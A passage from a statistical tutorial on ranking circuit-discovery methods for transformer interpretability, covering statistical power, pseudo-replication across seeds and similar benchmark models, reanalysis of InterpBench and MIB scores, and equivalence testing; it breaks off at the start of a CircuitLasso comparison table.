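Many papers run no test and simply put the method with the highest average first. The chance that this names the wrong method is easy to calculate if the differences follow a bell curve. Suppose A is truly better, with a d of 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.055, that is a lead of 0.011. The average difference over n models has a standard error of 1/√n in the same units, so the probability that it comes out negative is

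$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi(-d\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With 16 models, d√n is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and 21% of the curve lies below −0.8.

| True d | 5 models | 16 models | 86 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 21% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2% | almost never |

At a d of 0.2, a ranking based on five models puts the worse method first a third of the time. With 86 models, the order is right 97% of the time, but a t-test finds the difference significant only about 45% of the time. Someone who has to pick one of two methods, and loses nothing by picking either, should take the one with the higher average even if the lead isn't significant, but a published claim that one method is better needs stronger evidence than a higher average.

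Ranking three methods is harder than ranking two because every pair must come out in the right order. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, each by a d of 0.2, and the methods' scores vary independently around each model's difficulty. The complete order comes out right 39% of the time with five models, 59% with 16 and 94% with 86. A random order would be right 17% of the time. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge SP may well be this close, in which case 16 models give only modest evidence about their order.

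### Why significant leads tend to be too large

Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. With 16 models, the t-test is significant only if the observed d is at least 2.13/√16, or 0.53. If the true d is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 2.7. A typical sample of 16 models gives an observed d near 0.2, which is not significant, so only an unusually favourable sample produces a significant lead.

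Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. If the true d is 0.2 and the standard deviation is treated as known, the ratio is about 3 with 16 models and about 1.5 with 86. At 80% power, it is 1.12. They found that exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below 50%.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents, a significant difference of 8 percentage points. Research on sex ratios at birth suggested that the true difference, if any, was well under 1 point. The standard error was 3.3 points, so no estimate below about 6.5 could have been significant. Even if the true difference had been a full point, significant results would have overstated it eightfold on average. A sample of nearly 3,000 was too small for such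 a tiny effect, and 86 benchmark models can likewise be too few for a small difference between methods.

ACDC's narrowly significant lead over Edge SP is the InterpBench result most vulnerable to this problem. The average lead in those 16 pairs of scores is probably larger than the lead would be on new models of the same kind, so a developer who tries to beat ACDC by the published margin may be aiming for a number that partly reflects luck. The leads over EAP are much less vulnerable, because differences that consistent would have been significant in almost any sample of 16.

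Not everyone finds exaggeration ratios useful in practice. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends such calculations before and after collecting data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a recent reply to that article, argues that these calculations don't help researchers design or interpret a study, and favours testing against the smallest effect that matters.

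The critics are right that the calculation depends on a guess at the true lead, and a guess of 0.2 gives a very different ratio from a guess of 0.6. But the exaggeration happens whether or not anyone calculates it. Researchers can avoid much of it by reporting the average lead and its confidence interval for every comparison, significant or not, so that estimates that are low by chance are published as well as those that are high.

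### Resampling the benchmark models

Bootstrapping estimates how stable a ranking is without a formula. For InterpBench, a researcher would draw 16 rows at random from the benchmark's 16 rows of scores, one per model, putting each row back before the next draw. Some models then appear two or three times and others not at all. Drawing whole rows keeps the methods' scores on each model paired. The researcher averages each method's scores over the drawn rows, ranks the methods, and repeats the procedure, perhaps 10,000 times on a computer. If ACDC ranks first in only 6,000 of those samples, its first place is unstable.

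The five tasks from 2023 have only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible bootstrap draws, so all of them can be counted. ACDC has a slightly higher average than HISP, 0.717 against 0.709, and leads in 58% of the draws. The result of a draw depends almost entirely on how often it includes list reversal, where HISP leads by 0.377. ACDC leads in every draw without that task except one, which is a tie, and HISP leads in every draw that includes it at least twice. The bootstrap correctly indicates that this evidence is too weak to rank the two methods.

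ACDC beats SP in 100% of the bootstrap draws because it won on all five models in the sample, and the bootstrap can only reuse those models. The same five wins gave a p-value of 0.0625. If SP were better on a quarter of all such tasks, a sample of five would still include none of them 24% of the time. The 100% therefore measures how stable the ranking is when these five tasks are resampled, not the probability that ACDC is the better method.

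Bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow in small samples. When differences follow a bell curve, a simple 95% bootstrap interval contains the true lead roughly 85% of the time with five models and 92% with 16. The shortfall is negligible with 86 models. Skewed differences can make the shortfall worse, as they do for the t-test.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated language-model evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent numbers roughly follow a bell curve. They generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Bootstrap intervals and intervals from the normal approximation were both too narrow, including when two models answered the same questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95%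 interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about which accuracies are plausible.

Most of their simulations used right-or-wrong answers, for which the estimated standard error shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right. AUROC differences are less extreme, but the same thing would happen if two methods tied on every model. The general warning still applies to small circuit benchmarks. For ACDC's lead over SP in 2023, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.108, which excludes zero. The t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives −0.009 to 0.128, which includes zero. For normally distributed differences, the standard Bayesian analysis with an uninformative prior gives the same t interval, so researchers can follow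 most of the advice with an ordinary t-test function.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a number of data points above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that number depends on the data. The number of benchmark models needed for a trustworthy ranking also depends on the data. Sixteen models were plenty to show that EAP was worse than the others on InterpBench, but they are too few to rank ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge SP reliably unless the real gaps are large.

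### Getting more models

The easiest improvement is to run the five methods on all 86 existing models. This would cut the detectable d from 0.75 to about 0.3, if the tasks differ enough to count as separate evidence.

Detecting a lead of 0.01 would take about 154 more models if the standard deviation is 0.055. Gupta and colleagues report that training one of their models usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card, so training all 154 would take about 150 to 1,250 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible. They got 26 of their programs by prompting the language model GPT-4. The extra models are worth training only if a lead of 0.01 would change someone's choice of method. If it would not, the existing 86 models are enough to look for the larger leads that would.

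## What counts as an independent observation?

Training a new benchmark model can take hours, but rerunning a method on an existing one requires only a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Suppose researchers run methods A and B with ten seeds on each of 16 benchmark models. They get 160 paired differences instead of 16, but these are not 160 independent observations, because each group of ten comes from the same model.

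Suppose method A beats method B on 10 of the 16 models. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.45. If the researchers then run ten seeds on each model, and all ten produce the same winner, A has 100 wins out of 160 and the p-value falls to about 0.002. But the researchers have only counted each model's result ten times, so they know no more about how often A would win on a seventeenth model.

Statisticians use the term pseudo-replication for treating related measurements as if they were independent. Avoiding it requires deciding what counts as one independent observation, called the unit of analysis. For a claim about which method works better across networks, the unit is the benchmark model.

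### Ten seeds on 16 models

In practice, seeds give slightly different scores, so the copies are not exact. Suppose A leads by 0.02 on average, and the 16 average differences have a standard deviation of 0.055, as in the 2023 comparison of ACDC with subnetwork probing. On any one model, the difference varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A paired t-test gives very different answers depending on what the researchers count:

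| What counts as one observation | Observations | Standard error of the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark model | 16 | 0.0138 | 0.17 |
| A single run | 160 | 0.0045 | 0.00002 |

If the two methods were equally good on average, counting each run as an independent observation would still produce a significant result about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A standard formula converts repeated measurements into an effective sample size:

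$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of observations, $m$ is the number per benchmark model, and $r$ is the correlation between two differences from the same model. The ten runs on a model count as ten observations if $r$ is 0 and as one if $r$ is 1. In this example $r$ is 0.88, because 88% of the variation between single runs comes from differences between models. The 160 runs are therefore equivalent to 160/(1 + 9 × 0.88), or about 18, independent observations. Running a thousand seeds per model would raise that only to about 18.2.

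A researcher with only one run per model has not made this mistake. Seed variation adds to the spread of the 16 differences, so a test on those differences already accounts for it. Averaging ten seeds per model removes most of that extra spread, but here it only lowers the standard deviation from 0.058 to 0.055. When seeds matter this little, the computing time is better used on new models.

### Three ways to analyse repeated runs

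The simplest remedy is to average the ten differences on each model and then run the signed-rank test or t-test on the 16 averages. This gives the first row of the table.

Clustered standard errors keep all 160 differences but treat each model's runs as a group. The calculation sums each group's deviations from the overall mean before squaring, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error instead of counting as separate evidence. Evan Miller recommends this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for language-model tests in which several questions refer to the same passage. In the example, the clustered standard error is 0.0133, close to the 0.0138 from averaging. It is slightly too small because the basic formula assumes many groups. With five benchmark models it would be about 11% too small, so benchmarks with few models need a corrected formula.

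A mixed-effects model describes the two sources of variation explicitly:

$$d_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

A mixed-effects model treats the difference $d_{ij}$ on benchmark model $i$ with seed $j$ as the sum of A's overall lead $\mu$, the amount $u_i$ by which A's lead on that model differs from $\mu$, and random variation between runs $e_{ij}$. The software estimates how much $u$ and $e$ vary and uses both to calculate the uncertainty in $\mu$. With the same number of seeds on every model, the test of $\mu$ normally matches the t-test on the per-model averages. The mixed-effects model is more useful when some models have ten runs and others have two, or when the scores fall into groups in more than one way. But it needs enough groups to estimate the variation between them. With four or five benchmark models, it can wrongly estimate that variation as zero and then wrongly treat every run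 as independent.

For a benchmark like InterpBench, averaging first is usually enough, and readers can check it by hand.

### What each kind of repetition can show

Seeds are only one of the things researchers can vary when they repeat an experiment. A significance test over one kind of repetition supports claims only about that kind.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Claim a test can support |
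|---|---|---|
| Edges | Network, prompts, seed | On this network, the method ranks circuit edges higher than guessing would |
| Prompts | Network, seed | On this network, A's lead would hold for new prompts of the same kind |
| Seeds of the method | Network, prompts | On this network, A's lead is not due to a lucky run |
| Seeds of the network's training | Program | A leads on networks trained to carry out this program |
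| Benchmark models | The way of building them | A leads on networks of this kind |

A test over edges is easy to run because the edge AUROC is already a Mann-Whitney count. In the eight-edge network worked through at the start, 13 of the 15 pairs were in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Of the 56 ways to place three circuit edges in a ranking of eight, eight are at least as far from an even split, so the p-value is 0.14. The same AUROC on a network with hundreds of edges would usually have a tiny p-value, but it would still be a result about one network. The edges are also not independent. Two edges into the same attention head depend on the same computation, so a method that misranks one is likely to misrank the other.

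Researchers rarely retrain the benchmark networks, and InterpBench provides one trained network per task. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks for seven of their tasks with ten seeds each, accuracy after 20 passes through the data varied by no more than about 1 percentage point for some tasks and by 4 to 5 points for others. They did not test whether discovery methods score differently on the retrained networks. If the scores do differ, a method's lead on one trained network may partly reflect that particular training run. A test across many benchmark models accounts for this variation, as it does for variation from the method's seeds, because each model comes from its own training run.

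### Tests of a single circuit

Some published significance tests in this field are not about methods at all. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test whether one proposed circuit really does what its discoverers claim. They use five tests:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Good result for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Not rejected |
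| Independence | After removing the circuit, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added one, over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the full model better than a random circuit does, at most 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

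The minimality test compares the effect of removing each real edge in the circuit with the effect of removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the test adds a random path to the circuit, which is assumed to do nothing, and removes one of the path's edges. It repeats this 1,000 or 10,000 times, then compares each real edge with the results, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

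Shi and colleagues tested six circuits for equivalence, independence and minimality. The two from compiled Tracr models passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. The circuit for induction (repeating a sequence seen earlier in the prompt) passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges had little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

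Each observation in the sufficiency test is a random circuit, not a benchmark model. Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits from the same network, and the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to be significant. If they drew 10,000, beating about 9,050 (90.5%) would be enough. Drawing more is legitimate because the claim is about random circuits in this network. But a circuit could pass with a very small p-value even if the method that found it failed on every other network.

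A researcher could use the same tests to help compare two methods by running both on many benchmark models and recording which of the resulting circuits pass. Each model would then contribute one paired result to a sign test.

### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

Prompts are a larger source of variation than many circuit papers allow for. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when the prompts change. They tested the EAP family of methods on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

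They made 100 bootstrap datasets of prompts and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. They also created new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts. These are the averages across models and tasks:

| How the prompts changed | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differs from the full model's |
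|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% of prompts |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at a Jaccard index of 0.561 and about 88 at 0.790. The Llama circuits varied more than those from GPT-2 small, and training Llama to follow instructions made little difference.

The gap between the first two rows is puzzling. A new dataset is also a fresh random sample of prompts, so it should change the circuit about as much as a bootstrap dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise, but a new dataset has sampling noise too. The averages may also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

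To find where the instability starts, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and for EAP's estimates of the same effects it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts is accurate to about 10%. But a discovery method also has to choose which edges to keep, and small errors can move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. They acknowledge that a stable core with a changing fringe could explain some of their results. Edge AUROC uses the whole ranking and no cut-off, so it may vary less than the Jaccard index.

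The choice of settings changed the circuits even more than resampling did. For the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings, which varied the method, the way of combining prompts, and the type of replacement activation. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, for circuits of nine and six edges that shared one. However, all the IOI circuits in that experiment were poor. They had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

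They also tested nine strengths of corruption by adding random noise to the model's input instead of using a fixed corrupted prompt. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise strength of about 0.2.

Researchers choose a method's settings, whereas seeds vary by chance, so a significance test should treat EAP-IG with two sets of settings as two methods and not average over them. Prompts also vary by chance, but more prompts or seeds cannot replace more models. The 100 bootstrap circuits form 4,950 pairs, all from a single original dataset, and a test that counted every pair as an independent observation would give tiny p-values.

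Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The meaning of a fixed threshold depends on the size of the circuit, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 1% of the edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.005, compared with about 0.54 for two random selections of 70%.

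*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for EAP-IG across six language models and two tasks. Each average comes from only three resampled datasets, and the circuits keep 70% of the nodes. The overlaps are well above chance, but they are less impressive than they would be for small circuits, which overlap less by chance.

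Seth and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used a single seed, with 256 prompts to find the circuits and 256 to evaluate them. Three methods of the EAP family recovered all of the model's behaviour on the study's patching measure, and ACDC recovered 21%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to the seed, but the comparison has only one observation per method. Seth and colleagues also made every method keep the same share of nodes, which they say put ACDC at a disadvantage. They say they did not intend their experiments to establish a universal ranking.

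### Are the 86 InterpBench models 86 observations?

Separate benchmark models can also be too alike to count as separate evidence. Of the 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added to InterpBench after their comparison, about 40 apply one simple function, such as sine, cosine or adding 1, to each element of a sequence. Tracr compiles such single-position steps into MLP layers, so most of these models probably have nearly the same known circuit, from the input through a single MLP layer to the output. A method that finds this circuit in the sine model will probably find it in the cosine model.

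Some of the original 16 models may have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues replaced each circuit node's activations with their average and recorded how often the output changed. For eight of the 16, the smallest and largest effects within the circuit are identical, as they would be if the circuit had only one node. Such small circuits may explain some of the exact ties between ACDC, Edge SP and EAP-IG.

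Here r is the correlation between the paired differences on two similar models. It is high if A's lead over B on one such model predicts its lead on another. High scores for both methods on all of these models are not enough to make r high, because shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. Gupta and colleagues published no method scores for the 69 added models, so r is unknown, but the formula shows how much its value matters. The figures in the last column apply when the other 46 models are unrelated to each other and to the group of 40, and all 86 have equal weight in the average.

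| Correlation r | Effective number among the 40 similar models | Effective number among all 86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, all 86 models would be worth fewer than nine independent ones. This is worse than leaving out the 40, because they make up almost half of the average but provide only two observations' worth of evidence. Averaging their differences into one number and testing it with the other 46 would give an effective number of about 47, whatever the correlation. This would change the question slightly, since element-by-element functions would count as one kind of task among 47 instead of nearly half of all tasks, but the new question is probably the better one for most readers.

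Models with similar circuits can still get different scores. Case 33, the odd-or-even model on which ACDC did unusually badly, is one of eight that appear to have a single-node circuit, but ACDC did not do that badly on all of the other seven. After running two methods on all 86 models, a researcher could check whether the differences between the methods' scores vary less within the group of 40 than across the rest. If they vary about as much within the group, r is low and the models can count separately.

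Gupta and colleagues also trained the newer models differently. They combined the three training terms into one and swapped the activations of several nodes outside the circuit at a time, to stop one node from taking over the role of another that they had disabled. Reporting results for the original 16 models and the newer ones separately would show whether the change in training affects the comparison.

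### Eleven MIB scores from four language models

MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced, has a similar problem, and they published enough scores to work out its effect. Apart from one model with a known circuit, MIB uses ordinary language models, so it needs a way to score methods without an answer key. Mueller and colleagues start from faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces:

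$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much higher a network scores the correct answer than the answer that would fit the corrupted prompt. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component's activations replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that $m$ is the same for the circuit and the full network. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce $m$.

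Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits perform the task more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave more like the full model. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. If it were 0.9 at every size, CPR would be 0.9 and CMD would be 0.1, so the second method would be worse on CPR and better on CMD.

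These are the public test scores for the input and activation versions of EAP-IG. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC contains school science questions in an easy and a challenging version.

| Language model | Task | CPR, input | CPR, activation | CMD, input | CMD, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
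| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | MCQA | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 2B | IOI | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B | MCQA | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B | ARC easy | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | IOI | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | MCQA | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | ARC easy | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
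| Llama-3.1 8B | ARC challenge | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input version performs best on average on both measures. On CMD, it averages 0.068 and the activation version averages 0.095, but the entire gap comes from Llama's two ARC scores. The activation version is better in four rows, the input version is better in three, and four are tied. The rank totals are 12.5 for the activation version's wins and 15.5 for the input version's, and the exact signed-rank p-value is 0.86. Even if all 11 rows were independent, they would provide no evidence that either version tends to have the lower CMD.

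The difference looks much clearer on CPR. The input version wins in nine rows, ties in one and loses in one, and its loss has rank 4. The signed-rank p-value is 14/1,024, or 0.014.

But that p-value treats the 11 rows as independent, and five of them come from Llama. If Llama's structure suits the input version, that version could win all five for the same reason. Averaging the rows within each language model gives the input version leads of 0.03 for GPT-2, 0.20 for Qwen, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.29 for Llama. Four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible from counting wins with four models. A paired t-test on the four averages gives 0.052, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

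The rows also share tasks. IOI appears four times, so a method that suits IOI could benefit each time. Averaging by task gives five leads, all in favour of the input version, and a p-value of 0.0625, which is again the lowest possible with that many leads. The evidence on CPR leans towards the input version, but it is weaker than the p-value of 0.014 suggests, and more prompts for the same four language models would not make it much stronger.

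MIB's private test set has the same limitation, because it contains new prompts for the same 11 combinations. The signed-rank p-value for CPR on this set is about 0.10. That figure may result from a misprint, since the input version's three MCQA scores appear to be in the wrong columns. Moving them to the columns that best match the public scores would give a p-value of 0.02.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report eight new circuit discovery methods that three teams entered on MIB. They single out ensembles, which combine the edge scores of several existing methods, as a promising direction. The three ensemble entries cover only three of the 11 combinations: GPT-2 on IOI, Qwen on IOI and Qwen on MCQA. The best ensemble beats the input version of EAP-IG on CPR in all three, by 0.58, 0.25 and 0.03. With three observations the p-value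 cannot be below 0.25, and two of the three come from the same language model.

Another entry drops edges whose scores change sign when the prompts are resampled. It covers nine combinations and beats the input version on CPR in seven, but its two losses are fairly large, and the signed-rank p-value is 0.36 even if all nine count as independent. These comparisons may also use different prompts for the two methods. Arad and colleagues say all the scores come from the private test set, but the EAP-IG scores they list are the ones Mueller and colleagues published for the public set.

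## What does a non-significant difference allow one to say?

Gupta and colleagues mistakenly treat a non-significant difference (p = 0.099) as evidence that EAP-IG "is as good as ACDC for the tasks in the benchmark". The two methods may perform about equally, or 16 models may be too few to detect a real difference.

A confidence interval helps tell these possibilities apart. The average lead is unpublished, so suppose the 16 differences had a standard deviation of 0.055, as in the 2023 comparison of ACDC with subnetwork probing, and a paired t-test gave this p-value. ACDC's average lead would then be 0.024, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.053. The interval contains zero, so the lead is not significant, but it also contains 0.05, a lead that would matter to many people choosing a method. If the standard deviation were ten times smaller, the same p-value would imply a lead of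 0.0024 and an interval ending at 0.005, so hardly anyone would care which method they used.

This mistake is common in other fields. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examines the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals and estimates that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect.

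### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that two methods are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test then reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the true difference is at least Δ. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the researcher can claim equivalence.

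The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether method A could be ahead by Δ or more, and the other whether method B could be. For paired scores, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives formulas that amount to these:

$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \Delta}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \Delta}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

These are ordinary paired t-tests against −Δ and +Δ instead of zero. Equivalence requires $t_L$ to be significantly above zero and $t_U$ significantly below it. In the illustration above, a margin of 0.05 gives $t_L$ = 5.4 and $t_U$ = −1.9, and the larger of the two p-values is 0.04. ACDC and EAP-IG would therefore be equivalent to within 0.05. With a margin of 0.02, $t_U$ is positive, so the test does not establish equivalence.

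A 90% confidence interval for the difference leads to the same conclusion without the two tests. Here it runs from 0.000 to 0.048, which supports equivalence within ±0.05 but not within ±0.02. The level is 90% because each one-sided test uses 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

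Running both kinds of test gives four possible outcomes:

| 95% interval contains zero | 90% interval lies inside the margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Practically equivalent |
| No | Yes | A difference exists but is too small to matter |
| No | No | A difference exists and may be large enough to matter |
| Yes | No | Undecided |

A non-significant p-value can occur both when two methods are practically equivalent and when the data don't settle whether they are. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend stating the equivalence margin prominently and justifying it, since the conclusion depends on it.

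### Choosing a margin

Some fields have an outside reference point for the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives the example of back pain on a 100 mm scale, where patients start to report feeling slightly better at a difference of 9 mm. Drug regulators treat two formulations as equivalent if the 90% interval for their relative bioavailability (the ratio of the amounts of drug that reach the bloodstream) lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

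Circuit discovery has no conventional margin for treating two methods as equivalent, so the margin has to be based on a practical decision, such as whether to switch methods. A difference of 0.01 in edge AUROC means that, out of every 100 pairs of a circuit edge and a non-circuit edge, one method ranks one more pair correctly. If a researcher would switch to a faster method that ranks up to two fewer pairs per 100 correctly, the margin is 0.02. A margin stated as a number of wrong edges needs more care, because one wrong edge matters much more in a circuit of two edges than in a circuit of a thousand.

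When there is no practical reference point, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for comparing methods, because a benchmark with fewer models would get a wider margin, and larger differences between methods would then count as equality.

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that a researcher who sets the margin just outside the observed interval will always find equivalence. The guarantee against false claims of equivalence holds only if the margin is independent of the data. Their cases from drug regulation show that pre-specifying a margin is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their pre-specified margin of 2 percentage points, but a US advisory committee judged that margin too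 generous, and the drug was refused approval partly for that reason. The makers of the inhaled insulin Afrezza had set no margin, but regulators accepted that it was no worse than the alternative because the result fell within the standard margin for insulin trials.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report the smallest margin their data support, which is 0.048 in the illustration above, instead of testing a fixed one. If the researcher fixes the 95% level in advance, the true difference is smaller than this margin in at least 95% of studies. Campbell and Gustafson's objection applies to calling the result a successful test, since such a test could never fail, but not to reporting the margin as an upper limit that readers can compare with the margin they need. Reporting an upper limit is more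 honest when reanalysing published scores, because nobody can set a margin before seeing data that are already in print.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Researchers often want the probability that two methods are practically equivalent, which a p-value does not give. *Time for a change* describes a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test that gives something close to it. The researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence, which plays the same role as the margin. The paper uses ±1 percentage point for classification accuracy and notes that other fields may need a different value.

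The test gives the observed differences random weights that add up to 1. It then averages every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and computes the weighted share of these averages that falls below, inside and above the region. This is repeated with new weights, 150,000 times in the tutorial, and the probability for each of the three outcomes is how often its share was the largest. The prior is a single invented difference of zero with half the weight of a real one. Moving that difference from zero to either extreme changed the tutorial's probabilities by at most about 0.03.

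These are three of the tutorial's comparisons of classifiers on 54 data sets, shown next to the ordinary signed-rank p-values. AODE and hidden naive Bayes both extend the naive Bayes classifier, and the grafted tree is a slightly modified decision tree.

| Comparison | p-value | First is practically better | Practically equivalent | Second is practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
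| Naive Bayes and decision tree | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| Decision tree and grafted tree | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The top two comparisons are both non-significant. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are very probably equivalent. Naive Bayes and the decision tree are almost certainly not equivalent, but the data don't settle which is better. The two decision trees differ significantly, but by too little to matter.

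Confirmed equivalence is much rarer than non-significance. When the tutorial compared classifiers on one data set at a time, 341 of the 540 comparisons were non-significant, and only 74 of those (22%) had a probability of equivalence above 0.95 under a related Bayesian test. Forty of the 74 came from the two nearly identical decision trees. Without that pair, the figure is 34 of 291 (12%).

The probabilities also depend on the statistical model. For AODE and the decision tree, the probability of equivalence is 0.03 under the Bayesian signed-rank test and 0.51 under a hierarchical model, which also uses the variation between runs on each data set. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) tested the hierarchical model on simulated classifiers with a trivial difference. With 50 data sets, the ordinary signed-rank test found a significant difference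 in about 25% of simulations, and this share rose with more data sets. The hierarchical model behaved the opposite way and could declare the classifiers equivalent, but it sometimes missed real differences.

### Does CircuitLasso match EAP-IG?

Yin and colleagues list results for each benchmark model in their appendix, which gives us a rare chance to apply all this to published circuit discovery scores. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the network's activations and fits a linear regression that predicts each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. It uses neither activation patching nor gradients of the loss. They claim "efficiency at parity of accuracy". CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per model on average, compared with 49 for EAP-IG.

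They measure accuracy by structural Hamming distance, the number of false edges plus the number of missed ones, so lower is better. These are the averages over three trials for the main, linear version of CircuitLasso:

| Case | Edges in the known circuit | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
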